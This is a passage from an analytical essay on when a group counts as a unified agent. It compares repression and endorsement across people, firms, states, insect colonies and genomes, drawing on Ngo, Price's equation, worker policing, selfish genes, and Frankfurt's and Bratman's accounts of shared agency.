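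*What's So Great About Self-Control?* (Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht, 2017) followed 159 students at McGill University in Canada. The students set personal goals for the semester, answered questions on their phones for a week about their temptations and their efforts to resist them, and later reported their progress. Those who had felt more temptation felt more worn out and made less progress. How hard they had tried to resist was unrelated to their progress, and the statistical analysis suggested that there was no relationship, rather than one the study had missed.

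Later work has supported parts of this picture. Blair Saunders and colleagues (2018) combined five datasets on 2,641 people who had filled in the usual self-control questionnaire and taken laboratory tests of inhibition. In one test, they had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. People who described themselves as self-controlled did hardly any better on these tests, so the questionnaire doesn't seem to measure skill at suppressing a response.

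Another result suggests that suppression is less draining than many psychologists once thought. They believed that resisting one temptation used up a limited supply of willpower and left people weaker against the next. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a test of this idea in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found an effect close to zero. The students' feeling of being worn out may be real, but this result is a reason not to assume that repression burdens a mind as heavily as it burdens a police state, at least over the hour or so that such an experiment lasts.

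The two experience-sampling studies are limited because they rely on self-reports and show correlations rather than causes. A student may notice more temptations because she has already given up on her essay. People who now feel little temptation may also have suppressed a great deal of it years ago, until working became a habit. In that case coercion produced the harmony, as it may in a country where the third generation no longer knows what to object to.

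Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) tested the cause more directly in an experiment. They randomly assigned some students to protect their study goals for a week by changing their surroundings, for instance by putting distracting things out of sight, and others to resist temptation by willpower. The first group made more progress and reported less temptation. Putting a phone in another room removes an alternative, so it resembles coercion as defined here. It differs in that the desire for the phone often fades when the phone is out of sight, and the student then has no unwilling part to hold down. An employee who can't complain at work usually goes on wanting to complain.

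People may therefore succeed more often by having fewer inner conflicts than by winning more of them. This agrees with Ngo's view that individuals who repress their emotions can become more disciplined and so work long hours on useful things, but often enjoy themselves less and understand their own motives less well.

### When repression may be worth its cost

Ngo doesn't conclude that repression is always a mistake. He thinks it makes results worse on average but less variable, and that letting parts express what they want does the opposite. A married couple who stop sniping about the housework and talk about the fears behind it may end up much happier or split up. A government that lets dissidents speak may get useful reforms or a separatist movement.

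Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much the agent can lose and still survive. Suppose a firm that allows open argument about its strategy is equally likely to make 10 in a year or lose 2, while a firm whose owner forbids argument makes 2 every year. The first firm makes 4 a year on average, twice as much as the second. But if it has only 1 in reserve, it has an even chance of going bankrupt in the first year, so its owner has a good reason to put off the argument. With 20 in reserve, it could survive ten bad years in a row.

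Ngo's examples are a person whose career would end if he showed his emotions, and a country whose neighbours might invade while it was busy with internal politics. He adds that people probably repress too much on the whole, because their intuitions haven't caught up with how abundant the world has become. Most countries now face little risk of invasion, and a person who falls out with one community can usually find another.

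Kuran's model casts doubt on the claim that repression reduces variation. In the first of the ten-person societies, the number of protesters stays at one for years and then jumps to nine. Repression there prevents the small disturbances but not the large one. An owner who banned argument in the firm above might likewise usually get 2 a year, with a small chance each year of a mass resignation. Repression is therefore easier to justify in a short emergency, such as a siege, than as a permanent policy, because hidden grievances have less time to build up. Even then, the ruler loses information he may need, since people who are afraid to complain also won't tell him that the food is running out.

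Some parts also have aims that a coalition shouldn't try to accommodate. If a manager is embezzling, her colleagues ought to take sides against her, however much that disrupts their work. Ngo accepts that ordinary morality works partly by repressing antisocial impulses and the groups that organise around them, such as criminal gangs.

Ngo's historical example is less comfortable, because the groups involved were families. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that the medieval Catholic Church contributed to western Europe's later success by forbidding marriage between cousins, eventually including sixth cousins. Clans had used such marriages to keep property and loyalty within the family. As the clans weakened, people had more reason to join towns, guilds and monasteries with strangers. Ngo sees this as giving up some well-foundedness to gain coherence on a larger scale.

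Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues reported in 2019 that populations with a longer history under the western Church have weaker kinship ties today and tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. The comparison covers many countries and regions within Europe, but it is a correlation over many centuries, during which much else changed. Even if Henrich is right about the cause, it isn't clear that the Church coerced the parts of the larger society, since that depends on whether the parts were clans or people. The ban on cousin marriage weakened the head of a clan, who relied on marriages to hold his relatives together, but his niece may have been glad that she no longer had to marry her cousin.

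## Shared interest and enforcement in organisms and insect colonies

It is hard to say whether the Church coerced the niece, because nobody recorded what she wanted. A part's interests are simpler to define in biology, where a gene, cell or insect has an interest in whatever leaves more copies of its genes in later generations. Biologists can often work out whether a part gains or loses by cooperating, so they can ask whether a colony is united because its members gain from the same things or because something stops them from competing.

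### When a group counts as one organism

Every animal is a group of cells whose ancestors once lived alone, and the mitochondria inside those cells descend from free-living bacteria. A honeybee colony contains tens of thousands of insects, but one queen lays nearly all the eggs. Biologists want to know which groups count as organisms because they explain an organism's features by how those features benefit it. If a colony isn't an organism, there is no reason to expect its features to benefit the colony.

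Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, start from the fact that all organisms began as groups of simpler units. They propose that the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with almost no conflict. Under this definition, many traits that people use to define organisms are inessential. The parts need not touch each other, share most of their genes, develop from a single cell or even belong to the same species. A honeybee colony can therefore qualify as an organism even though its members are physically separate.

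*Contextual organismality* objects that such definitions treat a group as fixed. It recommends studying the conditions that strengthen or dissolve the group. For example, a bumblebee colony is usually peaceful in early summer, but later its workers may fight the queen and each other over who lays eggs.

The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own survival and reproduction. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives two cases where this unity partly breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome whose genes disrupt the production of sperm that carry a Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome. An ant infected with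 a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.

The infected ant climbs as steadily as one looking for food. A biologist can tell that the climb serves the fluke only by knowing how the behaviour evolved or what is inside the ant. Okasha's test is therefore stricter than a test of consistent behaviour. He thinks most organisms pass it because they have evolved effective ways to suppress conflict among their genes and cells, so on his account an organism's unity depends partly on enforcement.

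The philosopher Robert Wilson doubts that the test can draw a sharp line. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, he points out that we still treat people as agents despite a great deal of inner conflict. If unity comes in degrees, it is less clear when a biologist should stop treating the fly as the agent and start treating the chromosome as one.

### Two ways to remove competition

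Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when natural selection will shape a group as if the group were trying to maximise its own reproduction. They began with an equation by the geneticist George Price, which splits the effect of selection into two parts:

Expected change in a gene's frequency = cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + average of cov(*wᵢⱼ*, *pᵢⱼ*)

Here *pᵢⱼ* is the amount of the gene that member *j* of group *i* carries, and *wᵢⱼ* is that member's expected number of surviving offspring. *pᵢ* and *wᵢ* are group *i*'s averages. Covariance (cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The first term is selection between groups, in which a gene spreads if groups with more of it do better. The second is selection within groups, in which a gene spreads because its carriers do better than other members of their group, even if this harms the group.

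A covariance is zero if either quantity is the same for everyone. So there are two ways to make the second term disappear:

- **Shared genes.** If the members are clones, *p* doesn't vary within the group. One member may have more offspring than another, but this makes no difference to which genes spread.
- **Repressed competition.** If every member can expect the same number of offspring, *w* doesn't vary within the group. The members may carry different genes, but none can get ahead of the others.

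In one rowing crew, every rower cares only about the boat winning. In another, each rower cares only about his own prize money, but the rules split the money equally. Both crews row as hard as they can to win. If the organisers let the rowers compete for shares of the money, the first crew would row as before, but the second might start to quarrel.

The cells of an animal are close to the first crew because they all descend from one fertilised egg. So are the members of a Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of genetically identical animals. The genes in a body are more like the second crew. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of being included, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

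Gardner and Grafen then checked six links between natural selection and the idea of a group that maximises its reproduction. One link is that no new gene can invade a population in which every group is already doing as well as possible. All six hold when group members are clones. Four hold when something fully represses competition among members, and none is guaranteed when members differ genetically and can compete.

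The links that fail under repression concern improvement. Suppose a colony would be safer if half its members formed a defensive ring, but one member acting alone would achieve nothing. In a clonal colony, a gene for joining the ring is in every member or in none, so the first colony to have it gets a full ring. In a mixed colony, a new gene starts out in only one member, so it has no effect. A group that relies on repression can therefore get stuck in a stable but inferior arrangement. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, suggest that the missing links might hold if the new gene arrived in a whole colony at once, for instance by migration.

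Twyman and Gardner extended the analysis to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. They considered three cases, in which the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine everything the colony does. All six links hold in every case, although selection can act on the workers' genes only if the queen is related to the workers and so passes on copies of them. When the queen's genes determine everything, the workers are in effect an extension of her body. So a colony can behave like a single maximiser whether one insect controls it or several share control, much as a dictatorship and a good voting rule can both produce consistent judgments.

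These results are idealised. Gardner and Grafen doubt that any species is completely free of selection within groups, and recommend the superorganism idea only where such selection is negligible. Twyman and Gardner note that few species have a single queen who does all the reproducing. In many ants, bees and wasps, the workers can still lay eggs. In that case, all six links fail unless something else stops the competition.

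### Worker policing

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they have working ovaries. In bees, wasps and ants, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so a worker can still have sons. Whether her sisters benefit genetically from letting her do so depends on how closely related they are to her sons.

A worker shares, on average, half her genes with her own son and a quarter with her brother, the queen's son. If the queen mated with only one male, workers share three-quarters of their genes with each other and half as much, 0.375, with a sister's son. A worker then does better if the colony raises her nephews instead of her brothers. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. Their average relatedness is about 0.30, so a worker's relatedness to a nephew averages only 0.15. Each worker would still do best to raise her own sons, but she prefers the queen's sons to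 other workers' sons.

In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that when a honeybee colony received male eggs, the workers ate most of those laid by other workers but left far more of the queen's. Biologists call this worker policing.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether policing explains why so few workers reproduce. If workers refrain voluntarily, to benefit their relatives, they should refrain most where relatedness is highest. If they refrain because their eggs would be destroyed anyway, they should refrain most where policing is most effective. They compared the honeybee and nine species of wasp, the only ones for which they had all the necessary data. They counted a worker as reproductive if dissection found an egg in her ovaries at least half the size of a mature one. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less often workers' eggs survived than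 the queen's. If 2 per cent of workers' eggs and 80 per cent of the queen's survived, for example, policing would be 97.5 per cent effective.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
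| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, and the correlation was very strong (−0.94). Relatedness was a weaker predictor. More workers reproduced where workers were more closely related (0.82), which is the opposite of what the voluntary explanation predicts. Both results held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for the tendency of closely related species to resemble each other.

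Colonies that had lost their queen showed the opposite pattern. Policing stops in these colonies, and more closely related workers there were less likely to reproduce (−0.79). With a queen, honeybee workers are over a hundred times less likely to reproduce than Norwegian wasp workers, so honeybee colonies look much more united. But this apparent unity depends more on the conditions that a queen provides. Without a queen, the share of honeybee workers that reproduce rises from 7 in 10,000 to more than a third, while the share of Norwegian wasp workers hardly changes.

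Losing a queen changes more than the policing, though. Workers have no more queen's sons to raise, so a worker gives up less by laying eggs of her own. The evidence is also only a correlation, from a small sample of ten species. Workers much smaller than their queen might reproduce less because they are less able to. The correlation with size difference was weaker (−0.60) and fell just short of statistical significance, so this isn't a strong rival explanation, but the data don't exclude it.

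Very effective policing may also leave few worker-laid eggs to destroy. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that when the police destroy nearly every egg a worker lays, selection favours workers that don't waste effort on laying, an effect they call acquiescence.

Workers that police may not be acting for the good of the colony. Gardner and Grafen point out that a colony becomes a unit with its own interests only once policing has stopped the competition within it, so those interests can't explain why policing evolved. Policing has to help the workers who do it pass on their genes. In the honeybee, a worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for a brother, who carries more of her genes than the nephew would have. This doesn't explain policing in the hornet, whose workers share more genes with an average nephew (0.34) than with a brother. Wenseleers and colleagues have suggested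 that some wasp workers police selfishly, removing rivals' eggs in favour of their own.

### Whether the queen controls workers or informs them

A queen can act more directly to stop her daughters from reproducing. *A test of worker policing theory in an advanced eusocial wasp* identifies two forms of policing, either of which a queen may use: attacking workers that try to reproduce and destroying their eggs. Policing benefits her because she shares half her genes with a son but only a quarter with a grandson.

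A queen in a small colony can bully every worker, but a honeybee colony is too large for that. Many biologists once thought that queens in large colonies instead used pheromones to force the workers, their daughters, to serve them. Pheromones are chemicals that affect other members of the species, and workers exposed to a queen's pheromones often don't develop their ovaries.

Keller and Nonacs (1993), in *The role of queen pheromones in social insects*, distinguished *queen control*, in which the queen's pheromones make workers act against their own interests, from a *queen signal*, in which workers respond to information from the pheromones in a way that benefits them. If researchers don't know how the response affects the workers' interests, they should speak only of a *queen effect*. Keller and Nonacs argued that nobody had conclusively demonstrated queen control, and that it would be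 hard for evolution to maintain.

*Honest and dishonest communication in social Hymenoptera* explains why queens' chemical control of workers would be unstable. Workers that ignored a harmful chemical would leave more descendants, so immunity would spread. Queens would then need a stronger chemical, and the contest would weaken the colony in competition with others. Honeybee workers also carry the queen's pheromone around the hive, which would be strange if it harmed them. They would have good reason to spread a reliable signal that the queen is alive and fertile, because she produces their brothers and sisters.

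Researchers later looked for traces of such a contest. In 2014 Annette Van Oystaeyen and colleagues reported that similar waxy compounds from queens suppressed reproduction in workers of a wasp, a bumblebee and an ant. These insects' ancestors separated more than 100 million years ago, and an arms race should have changed the compounds so much that they were no longer similar. But in 2015 Etya Amsalem and colleagues found no such effect in another bumblebee species. Most researchers now favour the signal hypothesis, although the evidence hasn't ruled out control in every species.

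Even if the signal hypothesis is correct, workers may still be coerced. A robber who says "your money or your life" may be sending an honest signal, and his victim does better by responding to it. Similarly, a pheromone may reliably indicate to a worker that the queen is present and that her sisters will therefore eat any eggs she lays. Not laying eggs would then serve the worker's interests, as Keller and Nonacs require of a signal, but only because her sisters would eat them.

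### Cheating genes and the majority that suppresses them

*Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the same body. Some are on the fly's X chromosome. Such genes seem to be common, so it is puzzling that most animals behave as though all their genes benefited from the same outcomes.

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" suppresses cheating genes. A cheat harms nearly all the other genes in the body, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the cheat will tend to spread. Scott and West (2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. Following Leigh, they call the few genes that gain from distorting a trait the "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth."

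In the simplest version, a parent with one copy of an honest gene passes it to half its offspring. A parent with one copy of a cheat passes it to a larger share, (1 + *t*)/2, but has fewer offspring by a fraction *c*. The cheat spreads if

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

Suppose *t* is 0.6, so that 80 per cent of the offspring inherit the cheat, and *c* is 0.2. The cheat spreads, because 0.2 is less than 0.48. A gene that suppresses it can then spread if suppression reduces the animal's fitness less than the cheat does. A suppressor that reduces fitness by 0.01 easily meets this condition, but it wouldn't if the cheat reduced fitness by only 0.005.

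The rest of the genome therefore evolves to suppress selfish genes that do serious harm, but not those that do little. Scott and West also found that selection usually makes an unsuppressed selfish gene cause a stronger distortion, because that gets the gene into more offspring. Eventually it does enough damage that selection favors suppressing it.

Suppressors take time to appear, so some cheats will be unsuppressed at any given time. If each gene is equally likely to produce a cheat or a suppressor when it would benefit, the average distortion is a cheat's full strength multiplied by θ/(1 − θ), where θ is the cabal's share of the genome. Scott and West estimate that the human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome. The average distortion would then be about 4 per cent of what a cheat could achieve unopposed.

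Scott and West's model supports Leigh's idea, but it assumes that suppression barely reduces fitness and that suitable mutations arise. *Ancient gene drives* describes cheats that have persisted in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over or disappearing. Scott and West also define the individual's interest as the interest of the majority of its genes. The parliament of genes therefore serves the individual by definition whenever the majority wins, so the model can't be used to judge whether a majority ought to win.

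### Cancer

The cells of a body also need enforcement, even though they start out as clones. *Multicellularity in animals* compares development from a single cell with the strict monogamy from which the most integrated insect societies evolved, because both align their members' interests at the start. But cells copy their DNA imperfectly, and after billions of divisions some carry mutations that make them divide faster than their neighbours. Selection within the body favours those cells until they form a tumour. In Price's equation, *p* now varies within the group, so the second term is no longer zero.

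*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that there was no conflict between cells when the first many-celled bodies evolved, because these bodies were small groups of clones, but that conflict mattered later. Large bodies have several defences against it. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't. Eric Engels and colleagues reported in 2011 that organ-transplant patients in the United States, who take drugs that weaken the immune system, developed cancer about twice as often as the general population. Part of the increase comes from viruses that the immune system would normally control, rather than from damaged cells that it would normally kill.

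Something similar can happen to a bee colony. Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can produce daughters without mating. Since 1990, one line of nearly identical workers has spread through the hives of a neighbouring subspecies. Stephen Martin and colleagues found in 2002 that the hosts' workers fail to remove many of the intruders' eggs. The intruders lay eggs and do little work, and the colony dwindles until it dies. The biologist Benjamin Oldroyd has called them a social cancer. The intruders share almost all their genes and cooperate well with each other, so shared interest among some members of a colony can destroy it.

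### How far the comparison with people goes

Enforcement in these cases comes mostly from other members rather than from a ruler. Members that would themselves gain by cheating stop others from doing so. Workers do at least some of the policing in nine of Wenseleers and Ratnieks's ten species, and the queen polices alone only in the median wasp. Within a genome, any gene may produce a suppressor. The honeybee's near-perfect restraint therefore shows that policing by members can hold a large group together, but it is poor evidence about the coerced firm, where one owner does all the enforcing.

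A bee also doesn't support the arrangement in the way a villager might. Okasha stresses that a bee doesn't literally want anything when it eats an egg, and that saying it does is shorthand for how the behaviour evolved. This applies even more clearly to cells and genes. Biologists can say only that compliance serves a part's evolutionary interest, given what the other parts will do. That is much weaker than endorsement, which is a part's support for the joint plan or for the way the group chose it. The staff of the coerced firm also comply in their own interest, but they can ask whether they would have agreed to a firm that gave them no other choice.

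## What it means for the parts to endorse the joint plan

The staff may all say they agree with the firm's plan but mean different things. A saleswoman agrees because she thinks exporting is the best strategy. An engineer argued against the plan and lost, but agrees to it because the decision process seemed fair. A clerk agrees because he would lose his job if he didn't. A young manager agrees because the firm has spent ten years teaching her to admire whatever the owner decides.

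All four will do the same work on Monday, but different things would change their minds. The saleswoman would stop supporting the plan if exports lost money, the engineer if he found out someone had rigged the vote, and the clerk if another employer came to town. It is hard to say what would change the young manager's mind.

The saleswoman and the engineer clearly endorse the plan or the way the firm chose it. The clerk doesn't, because he supports only his own pay. The young manager's case is unclear because the firm has shaped the goals by which she judges the plan.

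### Three hard cases

The table applies the same four questions to an outvoted citizen, a worker with no other job and a member whose group has indoctrinated her.

| | Does she want the outcome? | Does she accept the procedure? | Is complying her best option? | Did the group shape her to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted citizen | No | Yes | Usually | No more than most people |
| Worker with no other job | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |
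| Indoctrinated member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The indoctrinated member gives the most favourable answers to the first three questions, so a successful cult would show more support than any democracy in a survey limited to those questions.

Suppose a citizen votes against a new airport and loses. In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out that a sincere democrat in this position seems to contradict herself. She thinks the state shouldn't build the airport, because it's a bad idea, and also that it should, because the majority chose it. Wollheim answered that she can hold both beliefs because they rest on different kinds of principles, one about airports and one about who should decide.

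When a voter obeys a decision she voted against, her obedience doesn't prove that she accepts the procedure, because the police would enforce the decision anyway. It would be better evidence if she found a clerical error that let her overturn the result undetected and chose not to use it. She may also stop accepting the procedure over time. If she belongs to a minority that loses every vote for thirty years, she has good reason to ask whether the procedure has ever benefited her.

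The worker's case resembles one that David Hume used in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Sailors carry a sleeping man aboard a ship, and he wakes up at sea. He doesn't consent to the captain's rule merely by not jumping overboard. He might still think her an excellent captain, so we can't tell from his staying aboard whether he approves of her. To learn more about him or the worker, we would have to change their alternatives. If a second employer opens in the worker's town and she stays at her job for 5 per cent less than the new employer would pay, she probably likes something about the job, though she may only be avoiding the trouble of changing jobs.

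The indoctrinated member is harder to test because she might turn down every alternative. Philosophers discuss similar cases as adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people adjust to fit what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster gave the example of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from learning. A villager who moves to the city and learns that she prefers it will still prefer it if she has to move back, while one who has only adapted will prefer the village again.

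The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting poverty often scale down their desires, so their reported satisfaction understates what they lack. In 2000 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were and didn't protest.

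An outsider can easily misread such a case. In 2002, the philosopher Uma Narayan wrote about women in a religious community in Delhi who wore the veil. Many of them disliked parts of the practice but valued the standing it gave them, and knew what they would lose by stopping. Narayan described them as bargaining with their circumstances, not as dupes. They were complying knowingly, and an observer who called them indoctrinated would have underestimated them.

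Adaptive preferences can arise without anyone intending them, but indoctrination is something people do to others. Bernard Williams proposed that if a power has used coercion to make people accept its justification, their acceptance doesn't count in its favour. John Christman suggested in 1991 that we ask whether a person would have resisted the process that formed her desire if she had paid attention to it. But thorough indoctrination can also teach her to approve of the process. A young manager who believes that the owner is wise will probably be grateful that he trained her.

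No test of her present opinions can avoid this problem. An investigator would learn more by asking how she came to hold them, whether she heard the objections from people who believed them, and whether she could have left. Upbringing shapes everyone, so the answers will be a matter of degree.

### Wholeheartedness in a single person

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt studied endorsement inside one mind by comparing two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, and he feels overpowered when he gives in. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug equally often, so like the two firms, they behave alike but differ in endorsement.

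Frankfurt explained the difference with second-order desires, which are desires about which of one's desires should lead to action. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should count as the person's own position any more than the craving does. Frankfurt later relied on the idea of wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted if she has no reservations about her position and no inclination to change it. A recovering alcoholic who longs for a drink every evening can still be wholehearted about staying sober, as long as she has no doubts about that commitment.

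Wholeheartedness is therefore endorsement by the person rather than by her parts. An alcoholic can be wholehearted about staying sober while still longing for a drink. The equivalent in a firm would be a board that has no doubts about a strategy the firm's staff detest. So Frankfurt's ideal is compatible with a good deal of suppression. That seems right for the alcoholic, because it is unclear what anyone would owe a craving, but wrong for the staff, because the strategy can make their lives worse.

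Frankfurt also held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with her desires. On this view the young manager's devotion is entirely hers, whoever produced it. There is then no need to find an original self that nobody influenced, but there is also no way to distinguish a convert from a victim of manipulation if both are equally devoted.

### Cooperating and merely taking part

Another group of philosophers asks what makes several people's actions into something they do together. Bratman (2008) limits his account to "modest sociality", small-scale activities such as singing a duet, in which nobody has authority over anyone else. On this account two people share an intention to cook dinner if four things are true:

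- Each intends that they cook dinner.
- Each intends this to happen by way of the other's intention as well as their own.
- Each intends their detailed plans to fit together.
- All this is common knowledge between them.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, illustrates the requirement about detailed plans with two cooks. The first wants to add water to a pan and the second wants to add wine. If the second secretly refills the measuring cup with wine, the first will pour it in and dinner will get made, but not in the way they both planned. Cooks who share an intention have to settle such a disagreement by talking or bargaining.

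The parts don't need to have the same reasons for endorsing the joint plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that Bratman doesn't require people's motives to fit together. One neighbour may want to paint a shared fence because it is peeling, the other because she hates the colour. But each person's commitment has to depend on the other's. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists this interdependence among Bratman's conditions, along with the requirement that people respond to each other as they act.

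Coercion conflicts with these conditions. Suppose you and I each intend that we go to New York, but I plan to get us there by locking you in the boot of my car. My plan works whether you intend to go or not, so we don't go together in Bratman's sense. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, assumes that people who share a cooperative intention can't rationally use deliberate physical force to make each other carry it out in a certain way. For example, if we are walking together, I can't rationally drag you down my favourite path.

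Threats are a harder case than force because someone who gives in to a threat still forms an intention and acts on it. In 2014 Bratman allowed that some coerced activity might count as shared intentional activity, even though it seems wrong to call it cooperative.

Shapiro argues that Bratman's conditions are too strict for companies, armies and governments, where many people do their part without caring whether the whole succeeds. In his example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't mind, since he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently never intended that he and Charlie paint the house, only that he would scrape it. But if Charlie changes his mind and they finish the job, Shapiro thinks they will have intentionally painted the house together.

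A further problem is that at a company as large as Microsoft, most employees have never heard of each other, so one person's intention can't depend on another's.

Shapiro therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. Someone must have designed the plan, at least partly, so that the members could carry out the activity by following it. Members accept it if they are committed to doing their own part and letting others do theirs. They must also settle their conflicts peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge. In a large group it is enough for most members to accept the plan, since some will always be lazy, rebellious or corrupt.

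Authority fits easily into this account. In another of Shapiro's examples, some friends appoint a captain for their sailing trip because they couldn't coordinate in a storm on the last one. Her orders settle disputes they would otherwise have to argue out. People who don't care about the goal need even more direction. When Charlie leaves, Baker needs Abel to tell him what to do, whereas someone who wanted the house painted would work it out himself.

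The coerced firm meets most of these conditions. Its staff do their jobs and let others do theirs, but they probably don't settle their conflicts openly, since the owner fires anyone who objects. A government that imprisons its critics plainly doesn't settle conflicts peacefully. So Shapiro's account fits indifferent participants more easily than frightened ones. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because he counts fighting a war with conscripts among the large-scale ventures that a theory must explain, and a conscript may accept his part of the plan only because the alternative is prison.

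Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that sharing an intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperating. Workers on an assembly line can cooperate without caring about the firm's profits. They can do so even if the firm's director makes every decision alone, provided that nobody undermines anyone else's agency. But if a footballer, Bryn, threatens her teammate Azealia until she agrees to let Bryn take the glory, Salomone-Sehr denies that they are cooperating, even though they may still share an intention to score.

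Salomone-Sehr proposes that people cooperate when their activities interlock in service of a common purpose and nobody undermines another participant's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. Two boxers in a clinch constantly adjust to each other but have no common purpose, so they aren't cooperating.

This proposal separates dictatorship in the social choice sense from coercion, since the old-fashioned director may decide everything and threaten nobody. It also deals with one way of shaping people's agreement. Salomone-Sehr mentions managers who encourage their staff to care about profits that will not really benefit the staff and may take strenuous effort to earn. If the managers succeed, the staff share more of the firm's intentions and the firm exploits them more easily, yet counting shared intentions would make this look like an improvement.

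### Conflicts that stay at one level

These accounts are all about how people come to act together. Well-foundedness is about what happens when they come into conflict, and whether that conflict spreads into each of them. Ngo borrowed the word from set theory, based on what he admits is a tenuous analogy with sets that have a bottom element. In a well-founded agent, the conflict stops at some level. He has no precise definition yet. In one of his examples, the partners in a well-founded marriage argue without trying to win by making each other feel guilty or ashamed.

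Ngo explains the idea with two imaginary countries that are equally divided. In Holistan, the east is hostile to the west. In Fractistan, the hostile groups are two religious or ethnic communities whose members live side by side in every town.

If Holistan's quarrel gets worse, the two halves may stop trading, set up rival governments and fight a civil war. But people in the east still trust their neighbours, and their town councils still work. The two sides can sign a treaty or become separate countries. Fractistan has no front line, so a full civil war is less likely, but every street has its own power struggle, and mobs may attack people in their homes. After a peace agreement, everyone still lives among former enemies. Ngo compares Fractistan with Rwanda, Bosnia and India before partition.

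| | Coherent? | Well-founded? | Do the parts endorse a joint plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistan | No | Fairly | No |
| Fractistan | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Yes | No | Some may, but many probably just comply |
| The willing firm | Yes | Probably | Mostly |

Holistan shows that an agent can be fairly well-founded without being coherent and without its parts endorsing anything in common. The parts can also endorse a joint plan without the agent being well-founded. In some countries, nearly everyone accepts elections as the way to choose a government, yet cousins stop speaking to each other over each election. Baker and Charlie could quarrel over the ladder without either feeling torn, because neither cares enough about the house.

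Ngo thinks well-foundedness helps explain why western Europe recovered so quickly after the Second World War. He sees the war as a conflict mainly between nation states, which left trust within each society largely intact. This fits less well for France, where the war also set collaborators against resisters, and for Yugoslavia and Greece, where it led to civil wars. American aid and the Soviet threat are rival explanations for the recovery.

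Readers of Ngo's essay objected that members should sometimes take sides, as when a manager is embezzling or when a body needs to attack its own cells because a virus has taken them over. One reader suggested that members should get involved only when something threatens the whole, but added that people would then fight over what counts as a threat.

Part of this objection is mistaken. An accountant who reports the embezzler has joined a conflict, but she may be wholehearted about it, and her department may be united behind her. By Ngo's definition, the firm becomes less well-founded only if the conflict divides the department or the accountant herself.

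The infection is a better counterexample. A cell that detects a virus will often destroy its own machinery and die, which is about as severe an internal conflict as a part can have. This makes the body healthier. The embezzler's closest friend in the office also ought to feel torn. Conflict within the parts is useful in such cases, so an agent can be too well-founded.

Another reader worried that the ideal would protect people from justified criticism, since a true account of someone's wrongdoing may well make them feel guilty. A defender of Ngo distinguished telling someone the truth from using guilt to manipulate them. The reader replied that people who complain of a guilt trip rarely ask which of these has happened.

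Ngo suggests that rival parts could sign "peace treaties", promising not to exploit each other's internal divisions. He sees liberalism as such a treaty between people of different religions and political beliefs. But he adds that a treaty doesn't make the parts coherent, and that incoherent parts are easily drawn into higher-level conflicts.

### A model in which every member can gain

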